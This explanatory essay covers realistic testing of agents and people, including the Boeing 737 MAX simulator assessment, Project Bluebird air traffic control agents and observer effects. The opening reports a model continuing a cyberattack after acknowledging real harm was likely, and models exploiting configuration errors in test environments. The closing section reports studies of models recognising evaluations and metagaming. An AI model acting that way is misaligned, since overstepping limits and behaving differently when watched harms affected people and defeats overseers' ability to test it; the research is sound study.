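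Testers shouldn't rely on an agent to stop when it notices that a system is real. When Anthropic edited the transcript of one earlier incident to add stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. The models in the earlier incidents were doing cyberattack exercises, and Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the result is a good reason to contain an agent with technical barriers as well as instructions.

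Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such barrier. An automatic classifier looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal tests and found several configuration errors that models had used, though none led to outside systems being compromised.

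Testers of the clinic's agent can keep most of the functional fidelity without any live connection. They can send its messages to role-playing participants and its prescriptions to a copy of the pharmacy system that accepts orders and replies as the real one would. Disabling the "send" button would also prevent harm, but the test would stop before anyone saw how the pharmacy or patient responded to a mistake. Shadow mode needs similar barriers, because an agent that can submit forms or place orders can cause harm even if nobody acts on its output.

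## The Boeing 737 MAX tests that left out the alarms

In 2012, Boeing had pilots try out a malfunction of the 737 MAX's flight controls in a full-motion simulator, but the test left out the alarms that accompany the malfunction in flight. Boeing judged that airline crews could cope with the malfunction. It later happened on two passenger flights, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, and all 346 people on board died.

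Most of the evidence comes from two official reports. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed the malfunction. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), is the final report on the Lion Air crash.

### How one sensor could push the nose down repeatedly

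The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. An aircraft stalls if this angle gets too high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. According to KNKT, MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

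MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the following happened:

1. MCAS tilted the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds, and the nose dropped.
2. The pilot pulled back on the control column. This normally interrupts automatic nose-down movements of the stabiliser, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was operating.
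3. The pilot pressed switches on the control wheel to tilt the stabiliser back, which is called trimming. This stopped MCAS but also reset it.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again, because the sensor still showed a high angle.

The danger came from incomplete corrections. Suppose the stabiliser starts at neutral, MCAS tilts it by 2.5° each time, and the pilot tilts it back by only 2°. Each cycle leaves the stabiliser another 0.5° out of position, and the fifth activation moves it to its physical limit of 4.2°. Long before that, the pilot has to pull much harder to keep the aircraft level.

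A crew could recover by trimming back fully every time. They could also flip two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

### What the pilots in the simulator experienced

When Boeing ran the 2012 assessment, MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. The pilots faced one unwanted movement up to that limit and one equivalent to the stabiliser running away for three seconds. Boeing ran these tests in a tightening turn and in level flight.

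Boeing created the malfunction by moving the stabiliser directly, at the same speed and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement, whatever its cause.

The test left out the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Besides triggering MCAS, a faulty sensor sets off the stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, so messages appear saying that the two pilots' instruments disagree.

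Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without unusual skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and follow any memorised procedures. According to KNKT, Boeing expected a response within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance.

On this basis, Boeing rated the malfunction "major", meaning that it might increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. The two more serious ratings were "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major malfunction was allowed to occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a hazardous one had to be rarer than once in 10 million, a limit that generally requires two sensors to meet. The "major" rating also let Boeing skip two detailed analyses required for a hazardous malfunction.

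In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit on MCAS movement at low speeds from 0.6° to 2.5°. The evidence conflicts on whether pilots tried the larger movement in the simulator. One part of KNKT's report says they did and rated it "minor", but two others say nobody simulated it. The NTSB says only that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the simulator after the change. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would trim out each movement.

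### What three crews faced

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the evening before the crash, with a different crew. One of its sensors read about 21° too high, probably because a repair company had calibrated it badly. The table compares the three flights with Boeing's assessment.

| | Boeing's assessment | Lion Air, previous evening | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
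| Cause of the movement | Boeing moved the stabiliser | Sensor about 21° too high | Sensor about 21° too high | Sensor up to 59° higher than the other |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airspeed and altitude messages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nose-down activations | Considered singly | 12 before the crew found the solution | At least 26 | At least 3 |
| Outcome | Pilots recovered | Landed safely | Crashed | Crashed |

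On Lion Air 610, the stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground. Within 12 seconds, the first officer called out a take-off configuration warning, a brake message and the airspeed disagreement. The captain soon asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer took nearly four minutes to find the right page of the handbook. After the crew reported a control problem, air traffic control gave them eight heading changes. The first officer also asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude, not realising that the radar screen showed a figure sent by the aircraft itself.

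For several minutes, the captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming against MCAS, but he never told the first officer that this was necessary. The first officer then took over and trimmed too little. By the end, keeping the nose up required a pull of 103 pounds, while the regulations allow at most 75 pounds, even for a short time.

The crews' first reactions were about as fast as Boeing had assumed. The captain of Lion Air 610 pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but did not trim until MCAS had run for ten seconds. The previous evening's crew reacted within two or three seconds, but took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out that they should use the cutout switches. Both crews would have passed a test that measured only the first reaction.

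The crew that landed safely had some advantages. An engineer had told their captain that the sensor had just been replaced, and another pilot travelling on board helped in the cockpit. One crew could therefore survive a fault that killed the next crew on the same aircraft, so a test with a few pilots could easily miss the danger.

The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. In November 2018, the FAA had ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The flight data suggest that the crew used them, but the stabiliser was already out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the switches appear to have been back on, and MCAS activated again.

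Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report gives repeated MCAS activations as the probable cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. France's investigation agency wrote that the crew's "inadequate actions" also played a role, particularly before MCAS first activated, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The dispute has limited bearing on how to judge the simulator test, because a test with pilots is supposed to reveal the mistakes pilots are likely to make.

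### Four weaknesses in the assessment

The best-supported criticism is that Boeing simulated the stabiliser's movement without the fault that caused it. Both investigations reached this conclusion, and Boeing confirmed what the test had included. The fault was also foreseeable. Boeing's records showed 25 stick-shaker activations in 737s during or shortly after take-off, mostly because of sensor failures, over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. That is very rare, but it was enough to suggest a test scenario.

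Both investigations also criticise the assumed pilot response, which Boeing took from guidance instead of measuring it under these conditions. For tests, separate FAA guidance on automatic flight systems uses a minimum of three seconds between a pilot recognising a fault and starting to recover. This convention is weak evidence of how long a confused crew needs to diagnose a fault. The NTSB points out that in 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry called for better ways to validate assumptions about pilots, so the problem went well beyond Boeing.

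The evidence about the later design change comes mainly from KNKT. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the higher limit but did not update the stabiliser safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it. This is good evidence that the change was poorly documented, but it is less clear how much of the larger movement went untested, because accounts of the simulator work conflict.

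The criticism that the test pilots were unrepresentative has the weakest support. KNKT says test pilots are normally exceptionally skilled and know more about an aircraft's design than airline pilots. But it also says they learn to imitate average pilots, and that airline pilots took part in a separate evaluation of the MAX's training requirements. Neither investigation compared test pilots with airline pilots in the same scenario. Whatever their skill, the test pilots probably had an easier task because they expected something to go wrong, and surprise can slow a pilot's response.

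### Putting the alarms back

In December 2018, investigators returned to Boeing's engineering simulator with representatives of Lion Air, Boeing and the regulators. This time they simulated the false sensor reading and the alarms it triggered, and varied what the crew had to do.

When the crew left the flaps extended, which kept MCAS off, they completed the checklists and returned to land without much difficulty. With the flaps retracted, MCAS made the aircraft harder to fly, but the crew could control it by trimming and solved the problem with the cutout switches. The investigators then recreated the accident flight, including the radio calls and too little trimming. They found that the radio was distracting, the airspeed checklist was hard to finish, and the repeated MCAS activations increased the workload. In another run, after two full activations without any trimming, one participant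 said the column was "too heavy".

The existing simulator could therefore reproduce much of what had made the accident flight so difficult, and Boeing would only have needed to run a different scenario on it. But the exercise doesn't show how many ordinary crews would have failed, because the participants knew about the crash and followed instructions, including one to trim too little.

KNKT also lists later simulator work by the FAA. The agency ran evaluations in November and December 2018, and its operational pilots and an international evaluation board tried the planned changes to MCAS in March 2019. The list doesn't describe the crews or scenarios, so it is weak evidence that these tests avoided the original mistake.

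### What changed afterwards

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. The most relevant is that manufacturers who rely on pilots to respond quickly and correctly to a fault should consider every alert that could accompany it. This was to apply to the MAX and all other large passenger aircraft certified in the US. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, write those methods into its rules, inform foreign regulators, and require systems that help pilots see which problem to deal with first.

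Congress adopted a similar principle in the 2020 Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now consider realistic pilot responses to alerts when they assess flight controls, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* says the Act also required the FAA to update its requirements and guidance on how pilots interact with the cockpit. How much this improves testing depends on which pilot responses the FAA accepts as realistic.

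Boeing also changed the aircraft. The plan that the FAA reviewed in January 2019, two months before the Ethiopian crash, made MCAS less vulnerable to false readings and allowed it to activate only once per high-angle event. The plan limited how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, so that pilots could overcome it with the control column alone. The FAA approved the final design and new pilot training in November 2020.

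Later rules deal with the alarms themselves. According to an FAA notice (2025), if a manufacturer applied on or after 27 December 2020 to certify a new large passenger aircraft design, Congress has barred the agency from approving it without a crew-alerting system that has certain functions. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA approved the largest MAX in October 2026, the first commercial aircraft certified under the full 2020 Act. Under separate requirements for the MAX, that approval started a deadline for existing MAX aircraft, which by October 2029 must have a system for dealing with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings.

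Being able to silence the stick shaker could help a crew diagnose the problem. KNKT suspects that the shaker's noise kept the Lion Air pilots from hearing the trim wheel turn, one of the signs Boeing had expected them to notice.

### Whether a better test would have prevented the crashes

The simulator test was arguably a minor part of the problem. Pilots should not have had to rescue an aircraft from one faulty sensor, and their manuals should have mentioned MCAS. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing also intended every MAX to display a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the message didn't work on aircraft without an optional indicator. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the MAX entered service.

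The Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash supports this objection. It was in effect a completely realistic test, with an airline crew and all the alarms. But the captain left the stick shaker and the cutout switches out of his report, the airline didn't treat the flight as a serious incident, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. A more realistic simulation would have been just as useless if Boeing had ignored the results or failed to record them.

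But the design depended partly on the test. If pilots had struggled in the simulator and Boeing had rated the malfunction "hazardous", it would have had to do the more detailed analyses. KNKT concludes that Boeing should then have avoided relying on a single sensor. The FAA had published the procedure before the Ethiopian crash, so disclosure was not enough to prevent it. A better test could well have prevented both crashes, but only by leading Boeing to change the design. Nobody can know whether it would have, since skilled pilots expecting a fault might have coped even with the alarms.

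### Planting the cause of an agent's error

Applying this to AI agents is an inference, but testers can easily make the same mistake. If they want to know whether nurses catch the ibuprofen error, the simplest method is to write a faulty draft and leave the patient's record correct. Any nurse who opens the chart then sees the warfarin immediately.

In the original example, the medication list is out of date, so the nurse's chart agrees with the agent. An old hospital letter or a call from the pharmacy may contradict both, and the nurse has to work out which source is wrong while other patients wait. Testing the draft without this confusion would probably overstate how often nurses recover from the error. Testers should remove the warfarin from the medication list, then let the agent, the chart and any automatic warnings respond as they would in the clinic.

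The mock intensive care ward had a milder form of this weakness, because the monitor and chart stayed accurate even when the advice was unsafe. If a real adviser recommended a bad dose because of a faulty blood-pressure reading, the doctor would see the same faulty reading and might be less likely to reject the dose. The extra signals can also help, such as a warning that a record hasn't updated since last week. Testers who leave the signals out can't tell which effect is larger.

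The test also has to continue after the first correction, because an agent that keeps reading the outdated list might offer ibuprofen again in its next reply or restore an order the nurse has cancelled. Even if a nurse fixes the first draft in ten seconds, the patient is still at risk until someone corrects the list. Testers should record how long that takes and how many nurses never get the list corrected.

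## AI agents for air traffic control, judged by controllers

Project Bluebird is aviation's closest example of testing AI agents in a simulated workplace with practitioners. It is a research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. The project has built a digital copy of the high-altitude airspace around London and developed agents that direct the aircraft in it. Instructors from NATS's training college have graded two of the agents on an exam for trainee controllers. Neither had passed by the latest published attempt, in August 2025.

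Controllers divide airspace into sectors. One person, the tactical controller, normally directs all the aircraft in a sector by radio, giving pilots instructions ("clearances") to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Any two aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If they are closer than both limits, the controller has lost separation. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that controllers already have software that predicts conflicts but doesn't suggest how to resolve them.

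### The digital copy and its agents

Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) describe the digital copy in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. The copy uses records of over 20 million flights since 2016 and a live data feed. Testers choose which sectors to simulate, and aircraft everywhere else follow their recorded or live tracks. An agent can therefore take over one sector and receive the traffic a real controller would have received.

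Controllers never know exactly how an aircraft will behave, because they don't know its weight, the precise wind or how quickly the pilot will respond. The digital copy reproduces this uncertainty by generating varied climbs and descents from a model trained on past flights. It can also delay the pilots' responses, and it gives the agent only a forecast of the wind. An agent that relies on exact predictions would often be wrong. Even the model's best single prediction of a Boeing 737-800's descent rate was off by 566 feet per minute on average, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model.

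The copy has some important gaps. It simplifies the busier, lower airspace around London's airports, and testers have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand.

Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam. Hawk follows rules its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon searches for an efficient set of routes that keeps all the aircraft apart. Neither is a language model, and both send clearances through software instead of speaking to pilots.

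### How instructors grade an agent

New trainees at NATS take a five-month course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting the course for AI agents with help from working controllers and instructors. Developers can run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises are kept from them, as they are from human trainees.

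The exam consists of three 30-minute simulated sessions. An instructor watches each session, grades the agent on a four-level scale in each area of competence and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then reads the three reports and rates each area as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass. No area has a fixed pass mark, but the assessor will usually forgive a small, isolated error and not a repeated one.

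Human trainees are graded in six areas and agents in four: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height. The agents' exam leaves out human factors, such as how a trainee responds to mistakes, and radio communication, which contributed to most of the airline incidents that Bürki-Cohen examined. Radio could be a serious obstacle for agents built on language models. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current models reliably reproduce the form of controllers' speech but fall short on its operational content.

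To check whether instructors agree with one another, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 sessions, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59. The researchers call this strong agreement, but two instructors could still easily disagree about a borderline candidate. Instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people. The study didn't test whether their grades predict how an agent would perform with real traffic.

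### Results of the 2025 exams

| Agent and exam | Areas rated satisfactory | Areas rated unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The written reports helped Hawk's developers improve it. In January, three aircraft left the sector at the wrong height, and one missed its target height by so much that it affected two sectors above. The assessor also found that Hawk's plans were short-term. The developers changed its rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed height.

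However, Hawk appears to have taken the same three exercises both times. If so, its developers had detailed feedback on the exam before the second attempt, and some of the improvement may not carry over to other traffic. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show how much does.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade, and say that current agents are nearing human proficiency in routine scenarios. This seems generous, because human trainees take the exam at the start of their training, and Hawk failed the area that matters most. A person who passes still has further training ahead. Examiners can also assume a person has abilities that an agent with the same grades may lack entirely, such as understanding a pilot who reports something unusual.

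Running the exam in real time revealed another problem. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic industry association CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon says developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blames a lack of processing power and considers the design sound. He may be right, but an agent that plans too slowly is no more useful to a controller than one that plans badly. A benchmark without time limits would not have revealed the problem, just as Penda's early testing did not reveal how slowly AI Consult responded when many clinicians used it.

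### Errors that left no loss of separation

Neither agent lost separation in any session, but the assessors applied a stricter rule that NATS teaches from the beginning, and rated both unsatisfactory for safety. Under this rule, a controller should *ensure* that aircraft will stay apart, even if the controller gives no further instructions and the aircraft don't behave as expected.

Suppose one aircraft is at 29,000 feet and needs to climb to 33,000. Another is flying level at 31,000 feet, and the two will come within 5 nautical miles of each other in four minutes. If the first climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, it will be 1,000 feet above the other after three minutes, so an agent might clear it to climb all the way. But if the pilot starts 30 seconds late and climbs at 700 feet per minute, the first aircraft will be at 31,450 feet after four minutes, only 450 feet above the other. A careful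 controller would first clear it to 30,000 feet and allow the rest of the climb once the two had passed.

Both choices would look equally safe in a simulation where the aircraft happened to climb quickly. Instructors found six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe clearance that it later corrected. If these came from one set of three sessions, Hawk made about one error every 13 minutes. Falcon also failed to ensure safety in several situations.

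Judging technique this way makes a short test much more informative. Ninety minutes without a loss of separation can't show that losses are rare, but seven risky decisions in that time are good evidence of a problem.

Software may also be able to find these errors. A simple count of lost separations would have missed them, but the digital copy also calculates what Pepper and colleagues call "assured-safety indicators". Neither paper compares those indicators with the instructors' findings, so it is unclear how many of the errors the software would have flagged. Developers could probably automate much of the check by replaying each clearance with many different climb rates and pilot delays. They would still need controllers to decide which risks matter and to confirm that the software's results matched their judgment.

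Some criticisms are harder to turn into a measurement. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers think aloud as they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. The display marked the other aircraft each agent was taking into account, and Falcon's display also showed its plans.

The controllers thought Hawk gave too much weight to the risk of one aircraft catching up with another, because the difference in speed was only 12 knots. They also couldn't understand why it kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own route, which one controller called "over controlling". Neither decision was dangerous, but unnecessary instructions take up a controller's time, and controllers could learn to ignore an agent that gives advice like this. One participant described becoming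 steadily more negative as an agent repeated the same mistake.

Falcon's full plans were informative but a lot to take in. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and don't report how many controllers took part, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of problems controllers notice than of how common those problems are.

### Assessing an agent and sharing a shift with it

In the exam and the think-aloud sessions, the agent controlled the traffic and people judged it, which tests whether the agent can do the job alone. But NATS intends to keep people in charge for the foreseeable future, according to *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), a Stuff article by a professor who works on the project. In the role the article describes, the agent would recommend clearances and the tactical controller would decide whether to use them.

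The closest reported test of shared work used past flights. Karp and Iannotta, in the magazine *Aerospace America*, describe a trial in which an agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while controllers directed the sector above it. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but the article gives no figures. Because the controllers handled a different sector, they didn't have to check the agent's advice while managing the same aircraft.

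| Controllers' role | Traffic | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the agent | Invented exam exercises | Results from January and August 2025 |
| Watch the agent and comment | Simulated | Preliminary findings from 2026 |
| Control the sector above the agent's | Past flights | A brief description |
| Accept or reject the agent's advice during a shift | Simulated or live | Apparently no results |

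The missing test matters because an agent's exam grade may not show how useful it would be as an adviser. Hawk failed, but it might still be useful if controllers reliably rejected its risky clearances. An agent that passed could cause harm if controllers stopped following the traffic closely and missed its rare mistakes. The mock intensive care ward tested whether doctors caught unsafe advice by mixing it with safe advice, and NATS could do the same with clearances. The software is largely ready, since Pepper and colleagues say controllers and agents can already work in the same simulation, where a controller can take over individual aircraft.

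A short simulation would capture only controllers' first reactions, though. One controller quoted by Stuff recalls that colleagues were nervous when automatic conflict alerts were introduced, but gained confidence as they learned the few situations in which the alerts were wrong. Controllers might learn an agent's weaknesses in the same way, unless its developers kept changing it.

### Whether agents have shadowed live traffic

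When the project began, the University of Exeter said it aimed to develop the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. The later, more limited plan was to run the agents in shadow mode in 2026. Karp and Iannotta explain that live flight data would leave the operations room through a one-way connection. An agent would direct digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty.

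There is no public evidence that this trial has taken place. The live data feed exists, but NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) mentions no shadow trial, and neither does the November paper by Procter and colleagues. NATS may have run one without publishing the results. In the CANSO interview, Cannon uses "live trial" to mean an agent's exam with instructors, not a trial on live traffic. The teaching case *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent advising controllers in live airspace, but the scenario is imaginary and, according to the case, the agent is still in simulation-based research.

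Even a successful shadow trial would leave some questions unanswered. If the agent sends an aircraft to 35,000 feet and the real controller keeps it at 33,000, the real flight no longer follows the agent's plan, so the digital copy has to simulate what would have happened. Controllers in the next sector will also be responding to the real aircraft, not the agent's version. The comparison should therefore be most trustworthy just after each decision and less so as the two versions diverge. Like any test in shadow mode, the trial also couldn't show how controllers would respond to the agent's advice.

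In the United States, the FAA already uses an AI tool called SMART in live operations, but for a different task, advising on congestion. SMART went live over Washington, DC, on 21 September 2026 and had helped reroute 180 flights by mid-November, saving an average of 10 minutes each, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). Those figures measure efficiency and provide little evidence of how safely an agent could keep aircraft apart.

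### A landing tool tested in simulation and at Dallas/Fort Worth

An older NASA tool, the Final Approach Spacing Tool, went from simulation to live traffic with controllers using its advice. It helped controllers near an airport line up arriving aircraft. *Design and Evaluation of an Air Traffic Control Final Approach Spacing Tool* (Davis, Erzberger and colleagues, 1991) describes a real-time simulation in which the tool reduced experienced controllers' workload and showed potential to increase the number of landings.

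Controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth used a version of the tool with real arrivals in 1996. Davis, Isaacson and colleagues report in *Operational Test Results of the Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool* (1997) that controllers accepted it well and that it appeared to increase the number of aircraft the airport could handle. The simulation had therefore correctly predicted the direction of the main benefit.

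The tool in the 1991 simulation told controllers which speeds and headings to give aircraft, but the version controllers used in the 1996 live test recommended only a runway and a place in the landing order. So the live test could not confirm that controllers would benefit from the more detailed advice, which is closer to what Bluebird's agents would offer.

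## How people and models behave when they know it is a test

The doctors in the mock ward knew that their patient was a manikin, and the pilots who assessed the 737 MAX knew that something was about to go wrong. Such knowledge can change how both people and AI agents work, so a simulation's results could be misleading about both the nurse and the agent whose drafts she checks.

### Hand washing in front of auditors

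Hospitals often measure hand hygiene by sending someone to watch the staff, so researchers have studied the observer effect on hand washing unusually well. Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic system that logged every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months and tracked the hospital's auditors. Hallway dispensers within sight of an auditor recorded 3.75 uses per hour, compared with 1.07 for the same dispensers a week earlier and 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time.

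The rate was still 1.50 in the few minutes before an auditor arrived, so auditors probably didn't just come at busy times. Inside patients' rooms, which auditors rarely entered, hand washing did not change significantly. According to Medical Xpress' *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014), the study covered only 12 audits, and it counted dispenser uses, not missed occasions for washing.

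The 60 staff who took part knew that the electronic system was collecting data for research. This may also have changed their behaviour, but a visible person in a white coat clearly changed it much more. Someone testing the clinic's agent should probably use software to record what the nurse does instead of standing behind her taking notes.

### Several effects with one name

People may behave differently when they know they are being studied. Researchers often call this the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where a research team studied workers' productivity between 1924 and 1933. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure it, 12 of which reported a statistically significant effect. In the eight studies where people knew they were being observed or studied, the odds of the behaviour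 changed by 21% on average (95% confidence interval 3% to 41%). But the studies differed so much that this average is of little use for predicting the effect in a new setting, and the reviewers conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect.

One common explanation is that people try to do what they think the researchers want. Another is that questions make people think about something they would otherwise have ignored. A tester who hides the observer would reduce the first effect but not the second. For example, the mock ward's question about stopping the AI's recommendation could have made people consider stopping it even if nobody had been observing them.

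The size of the effect also seems to depend on the task. In one study in the review, ten paediatricians joined what they thought was research on communication. They prescribed antibiotics inappropriately for 46% of viral infections when nobody was observing them and for 17% when researchers were recording the consultation. In another, obstetricians estimated babies' weights no more accurately when they knew researchers were checking their estimates than they had before.

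A doctor can choose to prescribe fewer antibiotics, but can't estimate a weight more accurately just by trying. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* similarly lists ease of compliance among the influences on the effect of being observed. If this pattern is general, a nurse in a simulation will open the patient's chart more often than she does at work, but she won't recognise a drug interaction she has never heard of. The evidence is thin, though, and a third study in the review found that going through cases with researchers made no difference to doctors' antibiotic prescribing.

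### Emergencies that pilots expect

Airline pilots regularly practise the same few emergencies in a simulator, and they usually know which one is coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a 2013 experiment on whether this practice prepares them for the same emergencies in flight. Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three familiar emergencies, first in the form used in training and then at unexpected moments.

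When the emergencies took a familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way. When the emergencies came as a surprise, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots. The pilots had the skills in both cases, but the routine version did not require them to notice the problem and work out what it was.

An examiner who used only the routine version would therefore have overestimated how well these pilots cope and missed the differences between them. The same could easily happen if a tester tells nurses that the study is about catching the agent's mistakes. The tester could just as truthfully say that it is about handling a morning's messages with the agent's help. Even then, once a nurse notices one faulty draft, she will suspect the others, so testers should report how many nurses caught the first error separately from how many caught later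 ones.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searched for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner, and they need more convincing before they report something ambiguous.

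Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied the effect in real work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms under invented names into the normal caseload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancer was still present in only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory in about three hours.

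| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers during normal work. All six laboratory readers spotted the same seven of those 15, and at least one spotted each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The difference in healthy cases was small and could have been due to chance.

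This is unusually direct evidence about simulation, because the same hospital's radiologists read the same images in a test and at work. The test understated their misses by more than half. The laboratory differed from normal work in other ways, so rarity may not be the whole explanation. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the difference, since radiologists should try harder when they think the patient is real. But radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, which could have made them more careful. For a developer who has only the test result, it makes little difference which explanation is right.

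Checking a written draft differs from searching an image, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to nurses. The direction of the effect probably does carry over, so the doctors' 83% in the mock ward, where one in three recommendations was unsafe, is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Testers can usually assume that people know they are being tested. Researchers have to find out whether an AI model knows, and the several methods they use can give quite different answers.

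The simplest way to find out whether models can recognize a test is to ask them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, where chance would be 0.5. People reached 0.92. Both found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent at work than when it showed an ordinary chat, which is a problem for anyone testing agents.

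A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. Besides asking the model, researchers therefore read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. Williams and colleagues used all three measures on GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
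|---|---|---|
| Model labels the transcript a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

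A model's written reasoning can also leave out what it has registered internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a pattern in the internal activity of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones. They derived it from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In every model, the pattern separated honesty-test questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7 in at least one layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that the model suspected it was being tested.

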